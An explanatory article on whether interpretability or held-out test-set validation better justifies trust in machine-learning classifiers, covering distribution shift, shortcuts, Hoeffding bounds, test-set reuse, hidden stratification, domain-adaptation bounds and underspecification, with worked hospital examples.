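# Interpretability and test-set validation as grounds for trusting a machine-learning classifier

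## What is the difference between testing a classifier and understanding it?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam for an email. In machine learning, a training procedure derives the program's decision rule from examples that people have already labelled, instead of a programmer writing the rule by hand. A developer deciding whether to rely on the classifier has two sorts of evidence. One is test-set validation, in which the developer runs the classifier on labelled examples not used in training and counts how often it is right. The other is interpretability, the degree to which a person can see why the classifier sorts cases as it does. Researchers disagree about how much trust each can support, especially when the classifier will be used on data unlike the test data.

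### Training and testing

A classifier is trained on pairs of an input x and its correct label y. A learning algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the error on those pairs as small as it can. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, describe the developer as having in mind a "true function" that gives the right label for any input. The developer knows what this function should do but cannot write down how it does it, and training finds an approximation. Infinitely many functions fit any finite training set perfectly, and the developer has only limited control over which one the algorithm finds.

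A program that had merely memorised its training examples would make no errors on them, so low training error is little evidence that a classifier will work on other examples. Developers therefore split their labelled data. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) describes the usual scheme. Developers use the training set to fit the model's internal numbers, and a validation set helps them notice overfitting, which is success on the training examples that does not carry over to others. They leave the held-out test set untouched until training is over, because repeatedly going back to it while revising the model would make their estimate of its performance unrealistic.

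The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test cases that the classifier gets right. Medical papers often instead report the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

A developer uses either score to judge how the classifier will do on cases outside the test, and how well this works depends on where the test cases came from. A distribution, written p(x, y), gives the probability of each combination of input and label in some population, such as the patients of one hospital in one year. Suppose a developer shuffles 10,000 patient records and sets 2,000 aside for testing. Every record had the same chance of being chosen for testing, so the two sets differ only by chance, and both are samples from the same distribution. The average error on the 2,000 records then estimates the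 average error over the whole population, which statisticians call the risk. Data from the same population as the training data are called in-distribution, and data from a different population are called out-of-distribution.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the population that supplied the test data and the population that the classifier meets in use. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting p(x, y) into factors: p(x) · p(y | x), the frequency of each input times the chance of each label given that input, or p(y) · p(x | y), the frequency of each class times the chance of each input within that class. The common kinds of shift differ in which factor changes. The online textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, has three:

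- Covariate shift: the inputs change, while the relation between input and label, p(y | x), stays the same. A classifier that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs now has to sort cartoons.
- Label shift: the class frequencies p(y) change, while each class looks as it did before. A disease becomes more common, though its symptoms are the same.
- Concept shift: the relation p(y | x) itself changes. Psychiatrists revise the criteria for a diagnosis, and the same patient now gets a different label.

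Castro and colleagues use more vivid names for roughly the same shifts in medicine (population shift, prevalence shift and annotation shift) and add acquisition shift, in which the scanner or the imaging protocol changes. In their example, a research team trains a prostate cancer model on images from a high-resolution 3-tesla scanner, mostly of younger men, and hospitals then use it with ordinary 1.5-tesla scanners on patients with a different mix of ages. The model then faces acquisition shift and population shift together. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures that the kinds of shift occur together more often than not.

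Each kind of shift calls for a different remedy. Under covariate shift, a developer can reweight the old examples to resemble the new population, using only unlabeled inputs from it. This fails if the new population contains inputs that had no chance of appearing in the old one. Under label shift, the developer can estimate the new class frequencies from the classifier's outputs, if the classifier was reasonably accurate to begin with and no new classes have appeared. Under severe concept shift, the developer can do little except collect new labels and retrain.

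No method copes with arbitrary change. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which the pictures stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. Someone who had only the unlabelled pictures could not detect the change. Any expectation about performance after a shift therefore depends on some assumption about how the old and new populations are related.

Sometimes the classifier causes the shift. In another of the textbook's examples, a lender finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans more often than applicants in sneakers, and starts using footwear to decide who gets a loan. Applicants notice, and soon they all wear Oxfords without having become any more creditworthy.

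### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

The lender mistakenly relied on a feature that correlated with repayment but had little to do with it. The standard example in image recognition is a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels. Photographs mostly show cows on pasture and camels in deserts, so the classifier can do well on ordinary photographs by using the background colour, but it then tends to label a cow on yellow ground as a camel.

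Researchers call such correlations spurious, but not always in the same sense. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it comes from chance or from a third variable that affects both of the others, rather than from one causing the other. Bell and Wang give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, which both depend on the phase of the moon. Their correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but a model that predicted the tide from the moonlight might do fairly well.

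Machine-learning researchers rarely use the causal definition. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers on the subject and found it in 12 (4%). More papers, 126 (44%), objected to correlations that fail to generalise to unseen data, 104 (36%) to correlations that are irrelevant to the task, 80 (28%) to correlations that do harm, and 53 (18%) to correlations that a human doing the same task would not use. A paper could fall into more than one category.

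The definitions vary partly for a practical reason: a causal claim is about what would happen if someone intervened, and nobody can intervene in a fixed training set. They also vary because developers want different things from their classifiers, and the definitions can disagree about the same correlation. For example, online comments that mention minority groups are consistently more likely to be abusive than other comments. A filter that used this correlation might generalise well but would still penalise innocent comments.

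In the complaint about generalisation, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the available data, but for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. "Elsewhere" has to mean particular populations, since no correlation holds in every conceivable population. Bell and Wang complain that researchers rarely say which populations they have in mind.

### Interpretable models, post-hoc explanations and mechanisms

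A developer who suspects a shortcut may want to look at the rule itself, which is easiest if the model is interpretable. An interpretable model is one whose whole decision rule a person can read and check, such as a short list of if-then rules, or an additive model, which computes a separate contribution from each feature and sums them. A black-box model is one whose rule people cannot read. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) defines the term to include both models whose calculations are too complicated for a human to understand and models whose owners keep the calculations secret.

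In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that the word "interpretability" covers several ideas, which differ in how readable a model has to be. The strictest, simulatability, requires that a person be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A model's type doesn't determine whether it meets this standard, since a very long rule list can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A looser idea, decomposability, requires only that each part of the model have an intuitive meaning. Even then, a reader can misinterpret a part. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, because the weight reflects an association given the other features, not necessarily a cause.

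A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black-box model's decisions that a separate method produces after training. The best-known method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* It explains one decision at a time. For a text, LIME makes many variants by deleting words at random, runs the classifier on each, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to variants closer to the original. The words with the largest weights in the linear model are the explanation. If a classifier diagnoses flu, LIME might show a doctor that "sneeze" and "headache" counted in favour and "no fatigue" against. Because the linear model only approximates the classifier, its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches what the classifier computes, has to be assessed separately. Ribeiro and colleagues aim for fidelity near the case being explained,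 and warn that features that matter there may not matter for the model as a whole.

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal computations by which a neural network produces its outputs. A neural network is a model made of layers of simple numerical units, and training sets the strengths of the connections between them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require such work to examine the network's internal parts and to support causal claims through intervention, for example by disabling a component and recording how the output changes. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) distinguish the field from LIME and related methods, which explain why a model made a particular decision, because mechanistic work addresses how the model solves a whole class of problems.

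Not everyone draws the boundary there. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats mechanistic interpretability as a third kind of explanation, because a post-hoc method may produce an explanation that just happens to fit the network's behaviour, whereas mechanistic work looks for the one that is actually in the network. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) classes mechanistic tools as post-hoc methods, because some of the main ones only approximate the network's internal activity. The dispute is partly about labels, but it also affects how far a developer can treat a mechanistic finding as a description of the network itself.

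### Trust as a feeling and trust as an expectation

People often say they want interpretable models because they could trust them. Lipton asked what trust means here. If it is simply confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is already trustworthy, and interpretability would serve no purpose. Anyone who thinks accuracy is not enough must mean something more by trust.

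Understanding a model may only make people feel more at ease with it, and that feeling is a poor guide to whether they should trust it. *Trust in AI* (2022) cites experiments in which people relied more on transparent models than on black boxes, even when the transparent models performed worse, and were less able to correct the transparent models' mistakes.

Lipton also describes senses of trust that concern performance but that a single accuracy figure does not capture. One depends on which cases a model gets right. People lose nothing by handing decisions over to a model that errs only where they also err, but there may always be an advantage in keeping a human supervisor if it errs on cases that people find easy. Another sense concerns the difference between the test and the job. Lipton argues that people ask for interpretability when a model's test-set performance does not match the real-world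 consequences of using it. The mismatch can lie in the goal, as with a hiring program that should be lawful and ethical as well as accurate, or in the data, as with a pneumonia model that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk because hospitals had treated them more aggressively.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines trust, in the performance sense, as trying to anticipate the effects of a model's behaviour when something is at stake. This is always trust that the model will do a specific thing in a specific context. The paper separates warranted from unwarranted trust and names two possible causes of warranted trust. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's observed behaviour, which a test supplies, while intrinsic trust comes from its observable reasoning process.

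One of their examples shows how testing a classifier can differ from understanding it. A two-class model is right half the time, no better than chance, but an explanation reveals that it is more likely to be right about some groups of people than others. Its overall accuracy is unchanged, but a user now has grounds to rely on it for certain cases. A test that broke the results down by group could have revealed the same pattern. Testing and interpretability compete as grounds for this kind of trust, which is a justified expectation about future performance.

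### The argument for understanding

Ribeiro and colleagues made an early case against relying on test scores alone, arguing that real-world data often differ from the validation data and that practitioners tend to overestimate their models' accuracy. In the current version, Barez and colleagues argue that whether success on a test carries over to use depends on the mechanism inside the model, which measuring outputs cannot identify. Two models may produce the same outputs, one by using robust features and the other by using shortcuts. This argument applies only if the models agree on the test inputs but differ on others, since models that agreed on every possible input would perform equally well on any new data.

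Set out in steps, and applied to classifiers, the argument runs as follows.

1. From a held-out test a developer learns how often a classifier is right on cases from the population that supplied the test.
2. Classifiers with different rules can earn the same score on those cases, and one of the rules may depend on a shortcut.
3. The population that a classifier meets in use often differs from the population that supplied the test.
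4. When the population changes, a shortcut may stop predicting the label. A classifier that depends on it then fails, while a classifier with a different rule may go on working.
5. The test score alone therefore does not tell the developer which classifier will go on working after the change.
6. A person who reads an interpretable model learns which rule it uses.
7. A person who knows the rule, and knows something about the new population, can judge whether the rule will hold there.
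8. Therefore, when the data are going to change, an interpretable model gives the developer a ground for trust that the test score does not.

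## What does a score on held-out data prove?

Statisticians can calculate how far a held-out test score is likely to be from a classifier's true performance without knowing how the classifier works. The same calculation applies to a five-line checklist and a neural network with billions of connections. This is the strongest argument for testing, because it gives a developer a numerical guarantee about a program even if nobody understands it.

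### The guarantee

Suppose a developer runs a finished classifier on n new cases chosen at random from some population. The classifier's true error e, also called its risk, is its average error over that population. The developer observes only the measured error ê, the share of the n test cases that the classifier got wrong.

Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, compares each test case to the toss of a biased coin. Whatever happens inside the classifier, it errs on a randomly chosen case with probability e. Testing it on n independent cases is therefore like tossing the coin n times to find out its bias. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* bounds the likely discrepancy with an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. The derivation is short:

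1. Let Zᵢ be 1 if the classifier errs on case i and 0 if it does not. The Zᵢ are independent, each has mean e, and their average is ê.
2. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level. Applied to exp(s·Σ(Zᵢ − e)), for any positive number s, it shows that P(ê − e ≥ t) is at most exp(−snt) times the mean of exp(s·Σ(Zᵢ − e)).
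3. Because the cases are independent, that mean is a product of n factors, one for each case. Hoeffding proved that each factor is at most exp(s²/8), so the probability is at most exp(−snt + ns²/8).
4. Choosing s = 4t makes this expression as small as possible, namely exp(−2nt²).
5. The same argument works when the measured error is too low instead of too high. Adding the two probabilities gives P(|ê − e| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²).
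6. Let δ be the risk of being misled that the developer will accept. Setting 2·exp(−2nt²) equal to δ and solving for t gives the margin.

The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|ê − e| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. The margin is then about 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 test cases and about 1.4 points for 10,000. If a classifier gets 8% of 10,000 test cases wrong, the developer can conclude that its true error is between 6.6% and 9.4%. The 95% means that at most one in twenty randomly drawn test sets would give an error rate that differs from the true one by more than the margin.

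The formula for the margin of error includes the number of test cases but nothing about the model or the size of the population. A test on 10,000 cases is therefore as informative about a billion patients as about a million. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

The margin is also wider than it usually needs to be, because the formula has to hold for every possible error rate. In Langford's example, a classifier makes 38 errors in 100 cases, and the formula puts its true error between 26% and 50% at 90% confidence. An exact calculation, which treats each case as a toss of a biased coin, narrows this to between 30% and 47%, and the improvement grows as the error rate approaches zero. Langford warns against a common shortcut, which assumes a bell curve and takes two standard deviations on either side of the measured error. If a classifier makes no mistakes, the shortcut puts its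 true error at exactly zero, with no margin.

Learning theorists have tried to guarantee performance on new data from the training data alone, using measures of how flexible a model is. According to Dive into Deep Learning, such guarantees might require trillions of training examples for a deep neural network, although these networks often work well after training on thousands. For large networks, a test on held-out data gives a far more useful guarantee than this theory.

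### What the guarantee assumes

The test cases have to be independent of one another. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The test set had about 4,000 recordings of brain activity, but they came from only seven people. Recordings from one person tend to resemble each other, so the test set contained much less information about people in general than its size suggested.

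The cases also have to come from the population the developer cares about, so the guarantee does not cover performance after a distribution shift. Langford calls independent sampling from a single distribution the only unverifiable assumption in the theory.

The labels have to be correct as well. If a share q of them is wrong, the measured error can be off by as much as q in either direction, and a larger test set does not correct this. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, has been the most influential test of image classifiers. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) reports new human judgements of its test photographs. Several models agreed with the new labels more often than the original labels did, so some of the predictions counted as those models' errors were correct and the original labels were wrong.

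Finally, the developer has to finalise the classifier before the test. Langford describes the procedure as a game between a Learner, who claims to have built a good classifier, and a sceptical Verifier. The Learner commits to one classifier before the Verifier draws the test cases. As long as they follow this order, the Verifier doesn't have to trust the Learner's honesty or methods. Developers break this rule more often than any of the others.

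### What reusing a test set costs

A developer who tries several models on the same cases has several chances to be misled. Each 95% interval can have a 5% chance of missing the true error, so with twenty models the chance that at least one interval misses can be as high as 100%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the developer has to divide it among the models. *Lecture 25 Generalization* (Chan, 2020) gives a bound for M models tested on n cases. The chance that the selected model's measured error differs from its true error by more than t is at most 2M·exp(−2nt²). For an overall risk of δ, the margin becomes √( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) ).

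For 100 models and 1,000 test cases, the margin grows from 4.3 points to about 6.4. For a million models it would be about 9.4. Because M is inside a logarithm, the margin grows slowly with the number of models, provided that the developer chose all of them before seeing any scores.

Usually the developer looks at one score, changes the model and tests again. The later models can then overfit to the test cases, which researchers call adaptive overfitting. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt showed how severe this can be with a method called the boosting attack. Suppose the test has 1,000 cases and two classes. An analyst submits 100 sets of random guesses and reverses every set that scored below 50%. Each set is now right slightly more than half the time on these cases, by luck alone. The analyst then combines the sets by majority vote, which adds up these small advantages. The combined classifier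 scores about 60% on the test but still does no better than chance on new cases.

The ten-point error exceeds the 6.4-point margin because that margin applies only to models chosen in advance. According to *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), an analyst who sees every earlier score can inflate the score of the i-th model on N cases by an amount of order √(i/N). For models chosen in advance, the margin grows only as √(ln i / N).

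This should be a serious problem for benchmarks, the public test sets that researchers share to compare their models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) observes that the case for a new algorithm largely depends on beating the best previous result on a benchmark, so researchers test on the same cases for years. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) notes that researchers had reported hundreds of results on ImageNet's 50,000 test images.

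### What happened to heavily reused tests

For a time, researchers thought they had seen test-set reuse cause overfitting. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) cited Kaggle as clear evidence of it. Kaggle competitions are well suited to checking this because the organisers usually divide each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Contestants see their public scores throughout the competition, but their private scores only at the end. Since the two parts come from the same population, a model that does much better on the public part has probably overfitted to it.

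Roelofs and colleagues made this comparison for 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions and some with as many as 35,000. They looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In most of these, the average difference between public and private scores was within two points, and the public average was about as likely to be higher as lower. Five competitions had larger gaps. In one, the organisers had not split the data properly at random. The other four had test sets that were very small or, like the brain recordings, contained few independent cases.

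Overfitting should be worst among the entries with the highest public scores. In the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions, Roelofs and colleagues found that public and private scores for the top tenth of entries differed by about one point at most. The gaps were often larger than chance alone would explain, so reusing the test set may have done some harm, but not enough to change which entries ranked near the top. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting.

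Reusing held-out data does measurable harm in some smaller-scale work. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examines searches over hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how fast the model learns. A search that goes too far can replace a good setting with one that only looks better on the held-out data. This happened in about 40% of the searches.

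Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes. They took images from the original sources, matched the original upload period, and gave labellers the original instructions. They then tested models from a decade of research on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 83% to 72%.

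Random variation could not explain the drop in accuracy, since the margin of error for the new ImageNet test was about one point. Either researchers had adapted their models to the old images, or the new images came from a slightly different population. If adaptation were the cause, the later models should have lost the most, because researchers had built them after more years of tuning on the old test. Instead, the more accurate models, which were generally the later ones, lost less. Each additional point of accuracy on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points for ImageNet, and the models' ranking hardly changed.

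Recht and colleagues then looked for the difference between the populations. To build the ImageNet test, they had shown paid workers grids of photographs and asked them to select those containing a given object. Some photographs won over nearly every worker, and others only a modest majority. The researchers assembled three test sets that differed in this respect:

| Average share of workers who selected each image | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
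|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

A seemingly minor choice about which photographs to keep changed the models' accuracy by about 14 points, even though all three sets contained correctly labelled photographs from the same website. The choice may not have made the test much harder or easier for people. In a preliminary experiment with CIFAR-10, the new images that were hardest for the models had little effect on average human accuracy.

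Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reuse might have caused about the same drop in every model's score, which their comparison would not reveal. The Kaggle results make this less likely, because both parts of the test came from the same population. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) also attributes most of the drop to distribution shift. The original 83% had a margin of error of less than half a point and may well have been accurate for the population the test data came from. But that population was so narrow that careful researchers who tried to sample from it again ended up sampling a different one.

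In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems argues that benchmarks worked even though researchers put test sets on the internet, against statisticians' advice to keep them locked away. He attributes this to the fact that the rankings of models carry over to new data, even though their accuracies do not. To test this, researchers built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images designed to resemble ImageNet only in size. When they retrained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

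A score on held-out data helps a developer choose between two classifiers. It helps a hospital much less in deciding whether the better one is good enough to use, because the hospital needs to know how many patients the classifier will misdiagnose.

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why reuse does so little harm:

- Models resemble each other. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, found that ImageNet models agree in their predictions far more than their accuracies imply. A hundred similar models give a developer fewer chances to be fooled than a hundred unrelated ones, and the paper proves that this similarity reduces overfitting.
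- Many tests have a large number of classes. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt showed that this makes the worst kind of overfitting substantially harder.
- Researchers may respond mainly to clear improvements. Blum and Hardt designed a competition leaderboard, the Ladder, that reveals a new score only if it clearly beats the previous best, which limits how much contestants can learn about the test cases. They suggest that the research community follows a similar rule without intending to.

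Recht and colleagues found little evidence favoring any one explanation. All the explanations describe how people happen to work, so a developer who searches more aggressively, or on a smaller test set, cannot count on the same protection.

Hardt thinks the protection is weaker for language models. Developers train them on huge amounts of internet text, and an evaluator often does not know whether that text included the test questions or similar ones. A worse model may then outrank a better one because it was trained on more of them. Hardt proposes training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them.

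### Groups that an average hides

Even a fresh test with correct labels and the right population yields only the metric the developer chose to calculate. Tobin, in *Testing & Explainability*, warns developers that a single metric for the whole dataset can conceal poor performance on an important part of it. Overall error is the average of each group's error rate, weighted by group size, so a classifier with 95% accuracy could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 5% of the population.

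In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2019) studied hidden stratification, in which a model performs unusually badly on subgroups that the labels don't distinguish. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers solid and subsolid tumours, in the centre of the lung and at its edges. These look different on a scan and differ in clinical importance, but a test that uses only the broad label combines them. The researchers found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subgroups.

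"Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging" describes three ways to look for subgroups on which a classifier performs poorly. In schema completion, experts add the missing subgroup labels to the test set so the developer can score each subgroup separately. In error auditing, someone looks through the classifier's mistakes for a pattern. In algorithmic measurement, a program groups similar cases into clusters and compares the clusters' error rates.

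The Hoeffding bound applies to any subgroup that the developer defines before the test, with n as the number of test cases in that subgroup. A subgroup that makes up 2% of a 1,000-case test has 20 cases, so its margin is about 30 percentage points. Collecting more cases from the subgroup would narrow the margin, but the developer must first know that the subgroup exists.

Developers usually divide their data by categories in their records, such as age, sex or hospital. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the groups on which medical classifiers fail often don't match these categories. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes failures that depend on properties of the image signal, which clinical records don't contain. Clustering may miss these failures too, because the usual methods group images by the network's internal representations,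 and training tends to make the network discard variation that seems irrelevant to the label. A difference in image quality may therefore cause errors without producing a distinct cluster.

### Failures too rare to test for

Some failures are unacceptable even if they happen once in a million cases, and a margin of 1.4 points is too wide to exclude such a rate. A test with no failures gives a much tighter bound. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−pn). Setting exp(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives p = ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. Rates above 3/n would produce a test with no failures less than 5% of the time, so the developer can rule them out with 95% confidence.

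A test of 1,000 cases with no failures shows only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. To establish a rate below one in a million, the developer needs about three million cases without a failure. If one failure occurs, the developer needs about 4.7 million cases.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered systems, such as aircraft controls, that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement runs for an average of about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before it fails. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concluded that the levels of reliability anyone can claim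 with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

Butler and Finelli allow an exception that is relevant to many classifiers. Testing takes less time when a system receives inputs rarely in use but testers can run it quickly. A system that handles one input a day and takes a tenth of a second per test would need about 1.3 years of testing instead of a million. A computer can also run an image classifier on three million scans in a reasonable time. But Butler and Finelli also note that someone has to determine whether each answer is correct. If a radiologist took one minute per scan, labelling three million scans would take about 25 years of full-time work.

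Butler and Finelli could not solve the problem by looking inside the system. They considered a design in which three separately written programs vote on each output. If each program fails once in a million runs and their failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testers would therefore have to show that joint failures are rare enough, which would again take an impractical number of runs.

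Butler and Finelli concluded that, for systems this reliable, developers must choose between design methods by extrapolation or by "nonexperimental reasoning". Reading a classifier's decision rule could supply some of that reasoning, for example by showing that a particular dangerous output is impossible. It would not be enough to establish a failure rate below one in a billion, because that rate also depends on how often difficult inputs occur.

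## Why can a classifier that passed its test fail on new data?

A classifier can pass a large, fresh and correctly labelled test and still fail elsewhere, because shortcuts can raise its test score.

### An example with two hospitals

Suppose hospital A wants a classifier for a disease that half of its patients have. The classifier receives two yes-or-no features. One is a sign of the disease, which agrees with the correct label 90% of the time. The other is a mark that one scanner leaves on its images, which agrees with the label 95% of the time, perhaps because staff send the patients they are most worried about to that scanner. Among patients with the same label, the two features are independent. At hospital B, half the patients also have the disease and the sign is equally reliable, but the mark agrees with the label only 50% of the time.

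Bayes' rule gives the best classifier for hospital A. Before the classifier sees either feature, the odds of disease are even. A positive sign multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.10 = 9, and a negative sign divides them by 9. The mark multiplies or divides them by 0.95/0.05 = 19. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

score = 2.20 × sign + 2.94 × mark

Here each feature is +1 for "disease" or −1 for "no disease", 2.20 is ln 9, and 2.94 is ln 19. The classifier predicts disease if the score is positive. Since the mark's weight, 2.94, is larger than 2.20, the prediction always matches the mark, even when the other feature disagrees.

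| Which feature is right | Share of patients at A | Share of patients at B |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 85.5% | 45% |
| Only the mark | 9.5% | 5% |
| Only the sign | 4.5% | 45% |
| Neither | 0.5% | 5% |

A classifier that follows the mark is right for 95% of patients at A and 50% at B. If the developer deletes the mark, the classifier follows the sign and is right for 90% at both hospitals. The classifier that follows the mark scores higher in the test at A but fails at B, and a larger test at A would only make the developer more confident in choosing it. With 10,000 cases, the Hoeffding margin is 1.4 points, much less than the 5-point difference between the classifiers at A.

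Anyone who reads the two weights can see that the scanner mark outweighs the sign of disease, but they have to know something about scanners, or about hospital B, to tell how the mark behaves there. Deleting the mark lowers accuracy by 5 points at A, and would lower it by 3 points at a hospital where the mark agreed with the label 93% of the time.

### What theory can guarantee about a new population

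Learning theorists have tried to bound a classifier's error in a new population using its error in the old one. The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a classifier with two classes, trained at hospital A and used at hospital B, it has this form:

error at B ≤ error at A + D + s + λ

- The error at A is what an ordinary held-out test estimates.
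- D measures how different the two hospitals' inputs are. Let H be the set of classifiers that the training procedure could choose from. Any two members of H disagree with each other on some share of A's patients and some share of B's. D is the largest difference between those two shares, over all pairs in H. A developer can estimate it without any labels from B.
- s allows for estimating D from a limited sample. With m unlabelled cases from each hospital and a risk δ of being misled, s = 4·√( (2d·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m ). Here d is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way.
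- λ is the lowest total error, at A plus at B, that any single classifier in H achieves. It is large if no rule in H works well at both hospitals.

The proof is short. Let h be the developer's classifier and h* the one with the lowest total error.

1. At B, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. The error of h at B is therefore at most the error of h* at B plus their rate of disagreement at B.
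2. By the definition of D, their rate of disagreement at B is at most their rate of disagreement at A plus D.
3. At A, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their errors at A.
4. Adding these up gives the error of h at A, plus D, plus the errors of h* at both hospitals, which together are λ. The term s enters when the developer replaces D with an estimate.

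In the two-hospital example, H is the set of linear classifiers on the two features. "Follow the sign" and "follow the mark" disagree on 14% of patients at A and 50% at B, so D is 0.36. The best single rule for both hospitals is to follow the sign, with a total error of 0.10 + 0.10, so λ is 0.20. Leaving out s, the bound on the error at B for the classifier that follows the mark is 0.05 + 0.36 + 0.20 = 0.61, and its actual error is 0.50. For the classifier that follows the sign, the bound is 0.66 and the actual error is 0.10.

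The bound is correct in both cases, but it ranks the classifiers in the wrong order. D and λ are the same for every classifier in H, so only the error at A differs between them. Estimating D from 10,000 unlabelled patients at each hospital would add another 32 points to the bound, at 95% confidence.

The developer also cannot calculate λ without labels from B. Ben-David and colleagues say that an absolute guarantee would require assuming a specific relationship between the two populations. In the example, if the mark agrees with the label in a share q of cases at a new hospital, the classifier that follows the mark has an accuracy of q there. No test at A can narrow down q, because it could be anything from 0% to 100% with the same patients at A. The developer can rule out low values of q only by using information from outside the test, such as labelled cases from the new hospital or knowledge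 of how the mark gets onto the image.

### Many classifiers with the same score

In the example, the wrong classifier scored higher on the test at A. The two classifiers could also have tied. If the mark agreed with the label 90% of the time at A, a classifier that follows the mark and one that follows the sign would both score 90% there. The training procedure might return either, and the hospital would find out which it had only at B, where the classifier that follows the sign scores 90% and the other scores 50%.

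In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different classifiers with about the same held-out performance. To look for this, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on the ImageNet photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of training, such as the connections' starting strengths.

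On the usual test, the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. When the researchers heavily pixelated the test photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs was little help in predicting its score on the pixelated ones, because the correlation between the two was weak enough to be due to chance.

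Most of the drop was common to all the copies, since the average score fell by 56 points and the copies differed from each other by only a few. How much they differed also depended on the change. When the researchers altered the photographs' brightness instead, the standard deviation was 0.3 points. A larger network first trained on about 300 million images scored 86.2% on the ordinary test, but its copies still varied by 1.9 points when the researchers changed the contrast.

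Simple models can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict the pressure inside a person's eye from genetic variants. People tend to inherit certain variants in clusters, so a model can use one variant in a cluster instead of another with almost no effect on its score. The models performed about equally well on British people, but differed much more on people the researchers classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the models' scores on the two groups was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the models ranked in the same order on both. A person could read every weight in such a model and still not know which variant in a cluster affects the eye and which is only inherited with it.

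### Pneumonia and the hospital's identity

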